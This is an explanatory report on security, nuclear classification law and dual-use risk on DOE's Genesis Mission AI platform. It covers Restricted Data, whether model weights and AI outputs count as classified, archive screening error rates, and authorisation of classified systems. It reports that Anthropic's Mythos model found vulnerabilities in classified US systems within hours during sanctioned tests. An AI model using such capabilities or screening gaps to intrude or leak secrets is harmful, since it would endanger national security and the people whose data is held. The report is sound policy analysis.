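# Security, Classification and Dual-Use Risk on the American Science and Security Platform

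## What the Platform is and what has to be protected

The American Science and Security Platform is a shared system of supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and laboratory instruments. The US Department of Energy (DOE) is building it for researchers in its own laboratories, other federal agencies, universities and companies. President Donald Trump ordered the work on 24 November 2025 in Executive Order 14363. The Platform serves the Genesis Mission, the order's name for a DOE-led federal programme to speed up science with AI. DOE wants the mission to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

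*The Genesis Mission Platform*, a short public description from the Department of Energy, lists computing systems, experimental facilities, data and "production capabilities" as the parts DOE is joining together. The production capabilities matter for security because the executive order refers to production plants and national security sites, which in DOE's case include the places where the United States makes and maintains nuclear weapons. DOE therefore has to run secret and public work side by side, partly with the same suppliers.

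### Why weapons and open science share a department

The arrangement is a legacy of the Second World War. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, created the first of today's national laboratories. A civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took them over in 1947 and kept bomb design together with open research on reactors, medicine and physics, because both used the same materials, machines and people. DOE took over both kinds of work in 1977. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the wartime sites, an open science laboratory with one of the world's fastest supercomputers is still only a few miles from a plant that processes enriched uranium for weapons.

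DOE owns 17 national laboratories. Ten belong to its Office of Science and do mostly open research. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026) puts their staff at 28,445 and their operating budget at $9.8 billion, both records. Three more (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous part of DOE that maintains US nuclear weapons. A series of security failures at the weapons laboratories persuaded Congress to create NNSA, which opened in 2000. The other four laboratories answer to other DOE offices.

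The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. Since then NNSA scientists have used simulations, inspections and laboratory experiments to judge whether ageing weapons still work, which has made them heavy users of supercomputers. They want AI for much the same reasons as university materials scientists do. ExchangeMonitor's *Gil: NNSA to pursue mission-specific research under DOE's Genesis initiative* (2026) reported that NNSA will combine shared AI infrastructure with research for its own missions.

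### What the executive order requires

Section 3(a) of the order, which the government printed in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gives the Secretary of Energy six things to provide:

1. Computing: DOE supercomputers and secure cloud systems large enough to train and run big models.
2. Frameworks for AI modelling and analysis, including AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own) to explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate workflows.
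3. Computational tools such as predictive models, simulations and design optimisers.
4. Foundation models, meaning large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, for each scientific field.
5. Secure access to datasets, whether federal, open or proprietary, and to synthetic data from DOE's own computers.
6. Experimental and production tools for automated experiments and manufacturing.

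The fifth item has its own legal conditions, which require access to respect classification, privacy, intellectual property and federal data-handling rules. The sixth has none, although it lets software control physical equipment.

Section 3(b) gives the Secretary a general duty to operate the Platform under security requirements that fit its national security and competitiveness mission, including the applicable rules on classification, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. The clause relies on existing rules rather than setting a new standard, and DOE officials must work out which rule applies to which part of the system. Most of these rules predate the need to decide whether a trained model is a document, a machine or an export.

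Only one security task has a deadline. Under section 3(d) the Secretary had 120 days, until 24 March 2026, to identify a first set of data and models, with metadata and provenance tracking (a record of where each item came from and how it has changed). By the same date the Secretary had to plan how to bring in datasets from other agencies, universities, federally funded projects and approved companies, with "appropriate risk-based cybersecurity measures", meaning protection in proportion to the harm a loss would do. Provenance matters for security because a reviewer who cannot tell where a dataset came from cannot tell whether someone derived it from a secret one.

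The two clauses on outsiders are stricter in tone and have no deadline. Section 5(c)(iii) requires the Secretary to set "uniform and stringent" access processes and cybersecurity standards for non-federal collaborators who use the datasets, models or computers, and to make them comply with classification, privacy and export-control law. Section 5(c)(iv) adds procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users and collaborators. Section 5(a)(iii) is milder toward the other federal agencies that contribute data. It directs the White House to devise methods that encourage them to adopt risk-based security measures. The drafters may have settled for encouragement because federal agencies are already subject to federal cybersecurity law. Still, the security of the pooled data depends on how well each agency protects its own copies.

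Section 6 requires the Secretary to report to the President every year on six topics: the Platform's operational status, progress in linking the laboratories, user engagement, research results, partnerships with companies, and any further authority or support that DOE needs. Security is not one of them. The Secretary could raise a breach or a vetting backlog under the first or last topic, and serious incidents would reach the White House by other routes. But a DOE manager who has to count users and results for this report does not have to count intrusions, late reviews or wrongly granted accounts.

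An executive order is also a weak legal basis for the Platform, because a later president can revoke it. This one also depends on available appropriations and gives nobody a right to sue. Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science and director of the mission, wants Congress to write the programme into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). If the order were revoked, the older statutes on nuclear secrets and exports would still apply, but the duties specific to the Platform, such as uniform standards for outside collaborators, would lapse.

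### How far the build has got

DOE began funding the Platform within a month of the order. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) reported more than $320 million in awards and described the American Science Cloud, a service for hosting models and data and distributing them to researchers, as the central part of the infrastructure. Also in December 2025, MeriTalk reported that 24 companies had signed up as partners. By February 2026, according to FedScoop, Gil was promising a "minimum viable product", a basic but usable first version, before the end of the year.

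The mission's first summit, held in Washington on 22 July 2026, drew nearly 800 attendees, according to ORISE (2026), a DOE institute that helped run it. On the same day, DOE's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) named 278 projects involving 342 institutions. Companies (157) and universities (142) far outnumbered the 16 DOE and NNSA laboratories. Universities were to lead 168 of the projects and the laboratories 87. DOE promised the teams access to the Platform, including agent frameworks, models from industry partners and supercomputer time. Selection only opened negotiations over funding. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) added that more than 15 agencies would contribute money, data and facilities. Neither announcement describes a working demonstration of the Platform.

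The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports that the portfolio had reached 297 projects by 8 October. The department's anniversary fact sheet of 24 November, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), reports that those projects involve 369 institutions. It also lists 20 participating agencies, $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners, and a first new supercomputer, Lux, in operation.

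Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, gives a more sober account from the day before, putting the number of agencies at around 15. The consortium of outside partners had grown from about 40 members in July to around 70. However, Congress had not passed a budget for the 2027 fiscal year, and both chambers had turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. Gil told Wilkinson that a huge amount of work remained to make existing datasets ready for AI. This is also a security backlog, because someone has to decide how sensitive each dataset is before it goes onto the Platform.

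DOE's July release refers to AI, but the October release refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)". The November fact sheet uses the new term even to describe the purpose of an order whose text uses "artificial intelligence". In writing on AI risk, superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. DOE applies the word to tools for designing microchips and separating rare-earth metals, so readers can take SI in its recent documents to mean AI.

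The order's own milestones are harder to follow than the announcements.

| Due date, counted from the order | What the Secretary had to do | Public state at 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 national challenges (sec. 4(a)) | DOE published 26 on 12 February |
| 24 March 2026 | Identify first data and models; plan for outside datasets, with cybersecurity measures (sec. 3(d)) | No public copy of the plan has turned up |
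| 21 August 2026 | "Seek to demonstrate" an initial operating capability for at least one challenge (sec. 3(f)) | DOE has unveiled the Platform, by Wilkinson's account; no formal declaration has turned up |
| 24 November 2026 | Send the first annual report to the President (sec. 6) | Gil's office issued a progress report and a letter; no sec. 6 report has turned up |

These gaps are weak evidence of anything, because the order calls for a plan and a report to the President but does not require DOE to publish either. DOE may have finished both on time. Either way, no one outside government can check the one security document that has a deadline.

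The research challenges that the Platform exists to solve best show how mixed its work is. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the first 26 had been published, and the list has since grown to 33. The current list, in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, places nine of the 33 under the heading of protecting the nation from emerging threats. Six of those nine deal with nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries: designing weapon components, developing new materials for deterrence, responding to nuclear threats, tracing nuclear material and bomb debris to their source, detecting proliferation, and speeding up experiments and production for deterrence. The other three cover biological threats, software analysis and space. The remaining 24 challenges range from childhood cancer to particle physics.

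The groups overlap. In July the White House listed the weapon-component challenge under American industrial strength, next to microelectronics and bioreactors, because faster design of large metal castings and forgings would also help ordinary manufacturers. The same knowledge can be used to make bombs and turbines, and DOE's reviewers will find this overlap in almost every nuclear or materials project.

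### What needs protecting, and from whom

The first thing to protect is the data, partly because there is so much of it. The Department of Energy says its scientific collections exceed 100 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Most of this data is harmless, but a small part is Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials, which is classified from the moment it exists. Companies' trade secrets and personal records fall between the two in sensitivity. Oak Ridge, for example, holds copies of the Department of Veterans Affairs' clinical records, with genetic data from its Million Veteran Program, in a secure enclave connected to the Frontier supercomputer. MeriTalk reported that House Democrats raised concerns about data privacy within weeks of the order.

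Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. They are much smaller than the training data, which makes them easier to steal. They can also reveal some of that data, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training material. Researchers at Oak Ridge have trained models on 1.7 trillion tokens (word fragments) of veterans' clinical text, and a thief with the weights might recover pieces of that text without access to the enclave. The same concern applies, with higher stakes, to a model trained on weapons simulations.

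Computing time is valuable in itself. An intruder can use a supercomputer for other purposes, corrupt the results of a long simulation, or stop the machine. Instruments add physical danger. The White House wants automated laboratories that scientists can run from anywhere in the country, and someone with a stolen login could use one to make or destroy something. The legal institute LawAI saw the order as a chance to modernise oversight of dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends, as AI, large datasets and automated laboratories are combined.

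People's access has to be protected because it can be used to reach the other assets. Each of the 369 institutions has staff, students and subcontractors who need accounts. An AI agent that runs a workflow with a scientist's permissions can access whatever the scientist can.

The Platform has to be protected from attackers with different aims. A foreign intelligence service may want weapons data or an early look at American industrial research, and it can wait years, work through a supplier or recruit a visiting researcher. Criminals want what they can sell, such as medical records, trade secrets, passwords and computing time. Strong defences at the edge of the network help against both, though a foreign service with years to spend will test all of them.

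They help much less against insiders, people with authorised access who do harm deliberately or through carelessness. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom the Manhattan Project had admitted to Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. Careless users are far more common than spies. A postdoctoral researcher who pastes a restricted table into an open model, or uploads a dataset to the wrong project, may never learn of the mistake.

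The last kind of adversary breaks no access rules, because anyone may use what DOE publishes, including someone who wants to build a weapon. DOE exists in large part to publish science, and in August 2026 it launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative. Passwords and background checks can't protect published material, so DOE can act only before publication.

International work involves all of these. Axios reported that DOE and Japan agreed in June 2026 to a $1 billion partnership to share information under the mission. Although Japan is an ally, sharing certain technology with it is still an export under US law.

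### The order of the work

A hypothetical project illustrates the tasks DOE has to do, in order. Suppose a weapons laboratory wants to predict how large metal castings cool by training a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a slow physics simulation. The laboratory has decades of records, some from weapon parts and some from commercial parts, and wants to work with a university and a foundry.

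Someone with the authority to classify must first decide which records are classified, and then whether a model trained on a mixture of classified and unclassified records is classified too. If it is, the laboratory needs classified computers to run the model on, and a named official has to accept in writing the risk of operating them with classified data. If it isn't, the model can run on the shared, unclassified side of the Platform, where DOE has to defend it against intruders.

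The laboratory then has to vet the people at the university and the foundry and monitor how they use their access. If one of the university's doctoral students is a foreign national, giving that student the model, even in an American office, can legally count as an export to the student's country, and DOE's rules on sharing nuclear technology may apply.

Even when every permission is in order, someone has to assess how much the finished model would help a country or group make a bomb, beyond what textbooks and commercial software already offer. A team with a biology or chemistry model has to make the same assessment for pathogens and toxic agents, and test the model for it. DOE needs these results to choose sensibly between publishing the model, restricting it to approved users and keeping it inside the laboratory.

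Mistakes early in this sequence do the most damage. If a reviewer wrongly marks the casting records as unclassified, the computer security, vetting and export check will all be too weak for those records, and every later official can follow the rules exactly without noticing the error. A wrong decision at the end is worse in one respect, because nobody can recall weights once strangers have downloaded them.

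## Deciding which data, models and outputs are classified

Before the weapons laboratory can train a model on its casting records, someone has to decide which records are classified and under which law. The United States has two classification systems that start from opposite assumptions, and a single page from a nuclear laboratory can fall under both.

### Two systems of secrecy

Most American government secrets are national security information. The rules come from executive orders, at present Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009. Under that order, information stays unclassified until an authorised official classifies it. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and the government must own, have produced or control the information. The official also sets a date or event for declassification, and most records of lasting historical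 value are automatically declassified after 25 years.

Restricted Data is classified from the moment it is created, without an official having to decide. Congress created the category in 1946. Section 11y of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 now defines it as all data about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to make energy, unless the government has declassified the data or moved it to another category. A physicist who sketches a new weapon part on a whiteboard has created Restricted Data before showing it to anyone. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified", although neither phrase is in the Act.

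DOE's regulation *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR Part 1045) makes the doctrine less absolute than it sounds. DOE presumes that new information within the definition is Restricted Data, but only until the Director of its Office of Classification has examined it. The Director considers whether publication would expose American weapons to countermeasures, help another country or a terrorist group build a bomb, or harm foreign relations. The Director weighs these risks against the benefits to public debate and economic growth, any savings to the government, and whether experts already know the information so widely that secrecy would look foolish. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the Director must not classify the information.

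The rule also gives the Director presumptions to start from. DOE presumes that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data. It presumes the same of the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if those properties are useful mainly for weapons work. Basic physics, chemistry and materials science are presumed unclassified, along with the date, place and approximate yield of past American tests. Officials may not use classification to hide mistakes, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. DOE's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the notice that introduced the present rule, traces these criteria and prohibitions to an earlier version, written partly to make the process more transparent.

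The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued on 29 May, would have made Part 1045 lapse after five years unless the Secretary extended it. According to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), DOE withdrew the measure on 9 July after critical comments but left a parallel proposal open. If Part 1045 lapsed, nuclear information would still be secret under the Act, but the rule's criteria, deadlines and procedure for challenging a decision would disappear.

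### Categories and levels

Several smaller categories surround these two.

| Category | What it covers | Who decides | How the protection ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security information | Military plans, intelligence, foreign relations and other subjects in Executive Order 13526 | An authorised official | On a set date or event, or by a later decision |
| Restricted Data | Nuclear weapons, production of special nuclear material, its use for energy | Congress, by statute | Only when DOE declassifies it |
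| Formerly Restricted Data | Mainly the military use of nuclear weapons | DOE and the Defense Department together | By joint decision of the two departments |
| Transclassified foreign nuclear information | Other countries' nuclear programmes | DOE and the Director of National Intelligence together | When DOE declassifies comparable American data |
| Unclassified controlled nuclear information | Sensitive details of defence nuclear plants and their security, and some declassified weapon information | DOE, under section 148 of the Act | When DOE finds that release would no longer do significant harm |

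Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of Defense have only moved it to a category that the armed forces can handle much like their other classified information. Unclassified controlled nuclear information is not classified, but DOE can still penalise people who disclose it. It is one kind of controlled unclassified information, the government's broad label for unclassified material that needs protection.

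Classification level is separate from category. For nuclear information, Top Secret applies where disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, and Secret where it could cause serious damage. Confidential, the lowest level, applies where disclosure could pose an "undue" risk to the common defence. The casting records from weapon parts would probably be Secret/Restricted Data (S/RD), and the laboratory could load them only onto computers approved for that combination of level and category.

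### From classification guide to declassification

The work begins with a classification guide, which lists topics and gives the category and level of each. DOE reviews its nuclear guides at least every five years. Few outsiders see one, because agencies have to limit even the unclassified guides to people who need them.

Anyone who produces something that might contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest level it could need, and mark it as a working paper, until an RD Derivative Classifier has reviewed it. These classifiers receive special training, renewed every two years, and may judge only subjects in which they are experts. They are called "derivative" because they apply an existing guide or copy the markings of an earlier document, and they have no power to make new policy.

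If no guide covers the subject, the question goes to the Director of the Office of Classification. The Director has 30 days to find existing guidance and 90 days in all to report a decision on new information. Meanwhile, the laboratory must protect the material as at least Secret. There is no long record of decisions on AI systems, so a laboratory that trains unusual models should expect to use this process often.

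The reviewer then marks the document. The inside pages have a banner such as SECRET//RD, and the front page has a warning about criminal penalties, the reviewer's name, and the title and date of the guide. Marking each paragraph is optional for Restricted Data, and the banner on a page may show the classification level of the whole document rather than of that page, so a reader can't always tell which sentence in an old report made it secret.

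A derivative classifier can decide how colleagues should handle a document but can't clear it for public release. Only the Director or a DOE official with delegated authority can do that, even if the author has already removed the classified paragraphs. Declassification requires a deliberate act by an authorised person. Restricted Data is not automatically declassified after 25 years or when it leaks, although a sufficiently credible leak can prompt DOE to consider declassifying it.

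Agencies look for mistakes by checking samples of their classification decisions. Staff with access are also expected to challenge markings they think are wrong, and the agency has 60 days to give a first answer. These checks find overclassification more easily than missing markings, because a scientist who can't share a harmless result has more reason to complain than someone who sees an unmarked secret page. Such a page may be noticed only when an expert happens to read it, and if it is already public, that expert is not allowed to confirm that it is accurate or secret.

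### Harmless facts that become secret together

Unclassified facts can form a classified statement when combined. DOE calls this classification by association. Suppose one public record shows that a foundry casts a certain alloy for a certain drawing number, and another links the drawing number to a warhead component. Together, the records could reveal what the component is made of. A derivative classifier who sees the connection may classify the combination.

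Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a compilation of a large number of similar unclassified items may be classified because of its "selection, arrangement, or completeness". For example, a thousand cooling curves for ordinary castings might be harmless individually, while the full set, cleaned and ordered by size and alloy, shows how to avoid defects that would ruin a weapon part. A derivative classifier can decide whether a compilation is classified if a guide covers it; otherwise, only the Director can. Classifiers never mark the parts of such a compilation separately, because no part is classified on its own.

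This rule is awkward for AI because people prepare training data by selecting, arranging and completing records. A team could start with only unclassified files, remove duplicates, fill gaps with simulated data and end up with a dataset that needs protection. Reviewing the files one by one would not catch this, so a laboratory also has to review the assembled dataset, and should repeat that review after each large addition.

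### Model weights

Part 1045 does not mention AI models or weights. DOE may have dealt with them in a guide that outsiders can't see, so the lack of a public statement proves little. Outside lawyers can only infer the status of weights from the rule's definitions.

Those definitions separate information, meaning facts, data or knowledge, from matter, meaning whatever carries the information in any physical or electronic form. Matter, including a file of model weights, is classified if it "contains or reveals" classified information. A language model that can reproduce a passage from a secret report contains classified information, even if the copy is imperfect. A surrogate model can reveal classified information even if nobody can recover any of its training data, because a user can ask it how a material behaves under the conditions inside a weapon and get a good answer. On this reading,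 such a model would be Restricted Data.

But a model trained on classified data isn't necessarily classified. DOE presumes that figures for total stocks of special nuclear material are unclassified if they reveal nothing about the weapons stockpile, even though calculating them may require adding up classified figures. Similarly, a model that learns to read 1950s handwriting from classified notebooks might retain the shapes of letters but nothing about weapons.

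It is hard to prove that a model's weights contain no secrets, because a tester who fails to extract one may have asked the wrong questions. Only a successful extraction is conclusive. Since the rule requires protection at the highest potential level before review, and a deliberate act to declassify afterwards, weights trained on S/RD will probably stay S/RD indefinitely.

Classified information can't be cut out of a model as it can from a report, because no one can identify the weights that hold it and delete only those. For documents, DOE advises putting classified material in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. The closest equivalent for a model would be for the laboratory to train the main network on open data, then train a small additional set of weights on classified data and keep those weights on classified computers. The main network would then need only the ordinary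 review for unclassified work, provided that nobody merged the two.

### When an open model writes a secret

A model that was never given classified files can still produce nuclear information, either by repeating a leak in its training data or by combining published facts. The Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data covers "all data" on its subjects and makes no exception based on how someone obtained them. Read literally, the definition could apply to a chatbot's paragraph based on textbooks as soon as it is generated.

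DOE's classification procedure depends on whose output is under review. Most people on the Platform will be working under an award or agreement, and the rule's definition of a contractor includes universities, companies and grantees at every tier, so their output would probably go through ordinary review. If classified output turned up on an unclassified machine, the laboratory would also have to find and remove the copies.

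Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify private work done outside any government contract. The decision must be in writing, neither official can delegate it, and DOE must announce it in the Federal Register but need not give details. In 2001 DOE used this power to classify parts of SILEX, an Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium. That decision covered only SILEX, and DOE has published no comparable notice about text written by an AI system, so the view that the power extends to a chatbot's answer is a legal inference.

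The best-known court test is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, visits to weapons plants and interviews. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent his draft to DOE to check its accuracy. DOE replied that the draft contained Restricted Data, and the government sued when the editors refused to remove the material.

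The government's case rested partly on information that had never been public, but the government also argued that facts from public sources could become subject to restraint when someone combined them into something dangerous enough. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions for building a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He also reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear war.

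The injunction lasted about six months. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports on open shelves at the Los Alamos library, which the government said it had declassified by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government dropped the case, the magazine published the article, and the appeals court never ruled on the merits.

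One trial judge has held, provisionally, that the government can stop a private person from publishing nuclear information. That ruling gives the born-secret doctrine some support, but not much. Many legal scholars doubt that a rule making private speech secret from its creation could survive a full First Amendment challenge.

The government's argument about combining public facts applies rather well to language models, but the remedy, an injunction, does not. Judge Warren was dealing with one manuscript, one publisher and a printing date, whereas a model can write a different version for each user in private. By the time a judge heard of it, there might be nothing left to stop except the distribution of the model. For DOE's own models, review before release is therefore far more useful than a lawsuit afterwards.

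Scientists with clearances may not confirm or correct suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because an adversary could infer from their reaction that it is accurate. A Livermore physicist who sees a public chatbot give a correct weapon detail can report it through secure channels but shouldn't post a warning that identifies it. If she copies the passage into a document of her own, she also has to send that document for review. Laboratories have to be careful in marking wrong answers too, because if they classified only the correct ones, anyone who obtained both sets could tell from the markings which were correct.

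### Output faster than people can read

On a classified system, the immediate problem is the volume of material to review. Software may sort documents, but the rule defines a derivative classifier as a trained person, so a program can't make the classification decision. Suppose a group of AI agents writes 10,000 pages of analysis a day and a careful reviewer can read 200. The laboratory would need 50 full-time reviewers.

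Under the rule, however, output from a classified computer needs no further review if it is a properly marked working paper, and marking a working paper takes no special authority. A system can therefore stamp everything with the date, the word "Draft" and the highest classification level its data could require. A qualified person has to review the paper only when it leaves the group that produced it, when someone files it permanently, or when the group has kept it for more than 180 days.

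That postpones the reading. At 10,000 pages a day, the agents would have written 1.8 million pages by the time the first review was due. The group could delete most of them, but it might lose the record of how a model reached a result. The 180 days also run from the last change to a document, a rule presumably written with human authors in mind, so a file that an agent rewrites every week could remain an unreviewed draft for years.

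The rule requires output that is neither a finished product nor a marked working paper to be reviewed under section 1045.30, but that section only lists definitions. The drafters probably meant section 1045.125, which contains a review procedure. A laboratory writing its own instructions for AI output should cite the correct section and add a limit, such as a review after a fixed number of days regardless of how often the agents have edited the file.

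### Mining eighty years of records

The largest test of these rules is a plan to turn the nuclear archive into training data. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, the first list of 26 research challenges, includes this plan as "Harnessing America's Historic Nuclear Data and Research". The archive covers more than eight decades of classified experiments and weapon tests, as well as unclassified nuclear science. Much of it exists only as handwritten notes, printed reports and photographs.

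The Department of Energy (DOE) wants software that reads the pages, interprets drawings, reconstructs three-dimensional shapes and links each design to the outcome of its test. The resulting datasets would be ready for simulation and held in a central archive with access controls that work across classification levels. In Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, said that there was doubtless interesting material in the archive that no one had found. DOE's current list of 33 challenges has no separate one for the archive. But a broader challenge on deterrence includes AI agents that would turn historical stockpile information into design choices, so the work appears to have moved there.

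Much of the archive can stay on classified machines, where a missed marking does limited damage. The risk arises when DOE moves the harmless part to the shared side of the Platform. As an illustration, suppose the archive has a million pages, 2% of which contain Restricted Data, and an automated screen catches 99% of those pages but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Pages with Restricted Data | Harmless pages | Total |
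|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a human reviewer | 19,800 | 49,000 | 68,800 |
| Passed as unclassified | 200 | 931,000 | 931,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The screen looks excellent but still passes 200 secret pages. These are hard to find afterwards because only about one in 4,656 passed pages is secret. An auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen passed pages would have roughly a one in five chance of seeing a secret one, and would have to read about 14,000 for a 95% chance.

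A second screen that also caught 99% would leave two pages undetected, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first screen's. Both would probably miss pages with faded film or bad handwriting. Either screen would also be hard to train. The obvious training examples are pages that reviewers have already marked, but a banner can show the level of a whole report, so many pages marked SECRET//RD contain nothing secret. A screen that reads single pages would also miss compilations, which the project is meant to create by matching designs to test results.

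After President Bill Clinton ordered most records older than 25 years opened in 1995, Department of Energy reviewers found Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data in files that other agencies had already declassified in bulk. Congress responded with laws in 1998 and 1999, and agencies still have to review historical records under the plan those laws required. Archivists could take the paper files off the shelves, but removing records from a dataset doesn't change a model already trained on them, and someone has to notify every laboratory and company with a copy of the model.

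### Weighing the two mistakes

A simple calculation compares the harm from over- and under-classification. Let *p* be the chance that a page is secret, *U* the harm from releasing a secret page and *O* the harm from withholding a page that isn't secret. Withholding does less expected harm when *p* × *U* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *O*. Before screening, *p* is 2%, so withholding is better if *U* is more than 49 times *O*. Almost everyone would accept that this is true of weapons data, which explains why old archives stay closed until someone has time to read them.

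For the pages that passed the screen, the break-even ratio of harm from a leaked page to harm from a withheld one is 4,655. An official who thinks a leaked page is 1,000 times as harmful should accept the result, but one who thinks it is 10,000 times as harmful should order another review. Nobody has measured this ratio, and it surely differs between a parts list and a weapon drawing. Officials can use the calculation to help decide how much checking is enough, but not to authorise the release of a page that DOE knows to be secret.

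Overclassification does harm, though it rarely causes a scandal. If the laboratory marks all its casting records secret, the university and the foundry can't use them without clearances and approved computers, and the project may shrink to a few people at one site. Reviewers spend time on harmless pages instead of dangerous ones. Staff who see the marking on trivial documents may also take it less seriously. Still, an official can correct overclassification later, and for nuclear weapons data I think the default of protecting first is right, so long as DOE pays for enough reviewers to get to the backlog.

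NNSA issued a request for information on 1 December 2025, one week after the executive order, inviting AI developers, cloud companies, universities and others to reply by 23 January 2026 (NNSA, 2025). A procurement site's summary of NNSA's *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025) lists three questions on data curation: how best to prepare scientific data for training, which technologies could anonymise sensitive data while keeping it secure, and how to build data repositories in a classified setting that are "FAIR" (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable).

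The last two questions are harder than they look. The FAIR principles come from open science, which aims to let strangers find and reuse data, whereas people with clearances are supposed to see only what their work requires. Even a good index could be classified by compilation, since it would show which experiments exist and how they relate. Anonymisation works for medical records because the secret is the patient's identity, and researchers can often study the disease without it. In a weapons record, the secret is usually the measurement. Removing the warhead's name and the test date may hide a dangerous association, but a model trained on the remaining numbers can still learn the physics that the law protects.

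## Running AI models on classified computers

The laboratory can load its Secret/Restricted Data casting records only onto a computer with an authorisation to operate, signed by a named federal official. Keeping the computer offline in a locked room is not enough. A frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models of its time) needs the same permission as other software before weapons scientists can use it on secret work. Frontier models usually come from companies where most staff have no security clearance.

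### How a system earns the right to hold S/RD

Federal agencies follow the Risk Management Framework, a procedure written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An interagency committee adds stricter requirements for classified systems, and DOE adds rules for nuclear data.

The system's owner first sorts the data into types, then rates the harm from a leak, from corrupted data and from an outage as low, moderate or high for each type. The casting records might rate high for secrecy and low for availability, since a week without them only delays the work. AI makes this step harder because an assistant that can search a whole archive may, like a compilation, be more sensitive than any folder in it. DOE also puts the most dangerous weapon data into "Sigma" categories that need separate approval, such as Sigma 20, which covers crude improvised bombs. The search software therefore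 has to check a user's permissions before the model reads a file, because a model may reveal anything in its prompt.

Next the owner chooses controls from a federal catalogue of more than 1,000, starting with the baseline that fits the ratings. For an S/RD machine these would include a guarded room, encryption approved by the National Security Agency (NSA) on any line leaving the site, disabled USB ports, and logs that administrators can't edit. A security plan records how the system meets each control. Assessors who did not build the system then inspect its settings, interview its staff and try to break in. They report the weaknesses they find, and the owner writes a dated plan for fixing them.

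The authorising official reads all this and can sign, sign with conditions or refuse. The official has to be a federal employee, although contractors run the weapons laboratories day to day. Every system has some remaining weaknesses, so the official decides whether the work justifies the risk. An authorisation often lasts three years, or continues as long as the owner keeps monitoring the system properly.

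Most problems with an authorisation arise after it is signed. Administrators add accounts, install tools and connect equipment until the machine no longer matches its security plan. The signs are often routine, such as a device missing from the inventory or a repair months overdue.

Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported on tests that the AI company Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner, attributing the information to the head of the NSA, had told a hearing that the model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official made a weaker claim, that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Neither account mentions DOE. Even the weaker claim suggests that a signed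 authorisation is poor evidence that a system can withstand an attacker with a good AI model, since all classified systems in regular use should have been authorised.

### One authorisation for many sites

NNSA has eight main sites, counting laboratories, production plants and the Nevada test site. If each built its own classified AI system, eight teams would assess much the same controls. With an enterprise authorisation, one official accepts the risk of a shared platform for the whole organisation. The sites then inherit the platform's controls, such as guards at the data centre, and assess only the controls they add.

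Sharing a platform reduces the number of security assessments because the controls it supplies are assessed only once. If a system needs *c* controls, the platform supplies *s* of them and there are *n* sites, then separate systems take *n* × *c* assessments and a shared one takes *s* + *n* × (*c* − *s*). With invented but plausible figures of 400 controls, 250 of them shared, eight sites would need 1,450 assessments instead of 3,200. But a site that inherits a control also inherits any mistake in it, and may assume that someone else checked it. Each site therefore needs a written list showing whether the cloud company, NNSA or the site itself is responsible for each control.

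The shared platform opened on 30 June 2026, when NNSA (2026) announced an S/RD Enterprise Cloud built with Amazon Web Services (AWS). NNSA described it as the first cloud environment with enterprise authorisation to process S/RD. Some reports made the broader claim that it was the first cloud authorised for such data at all. The cloud supports product development and digital engineering, advanced computing and simulation, and data analysis. Design laboratories and production plants can use the same tools, with boundaries between them. The cloud will also host NNSA's first Genesis Mission workloads. NNSA did not publish the controls, the name of the authorising official or a list of the AI models available.

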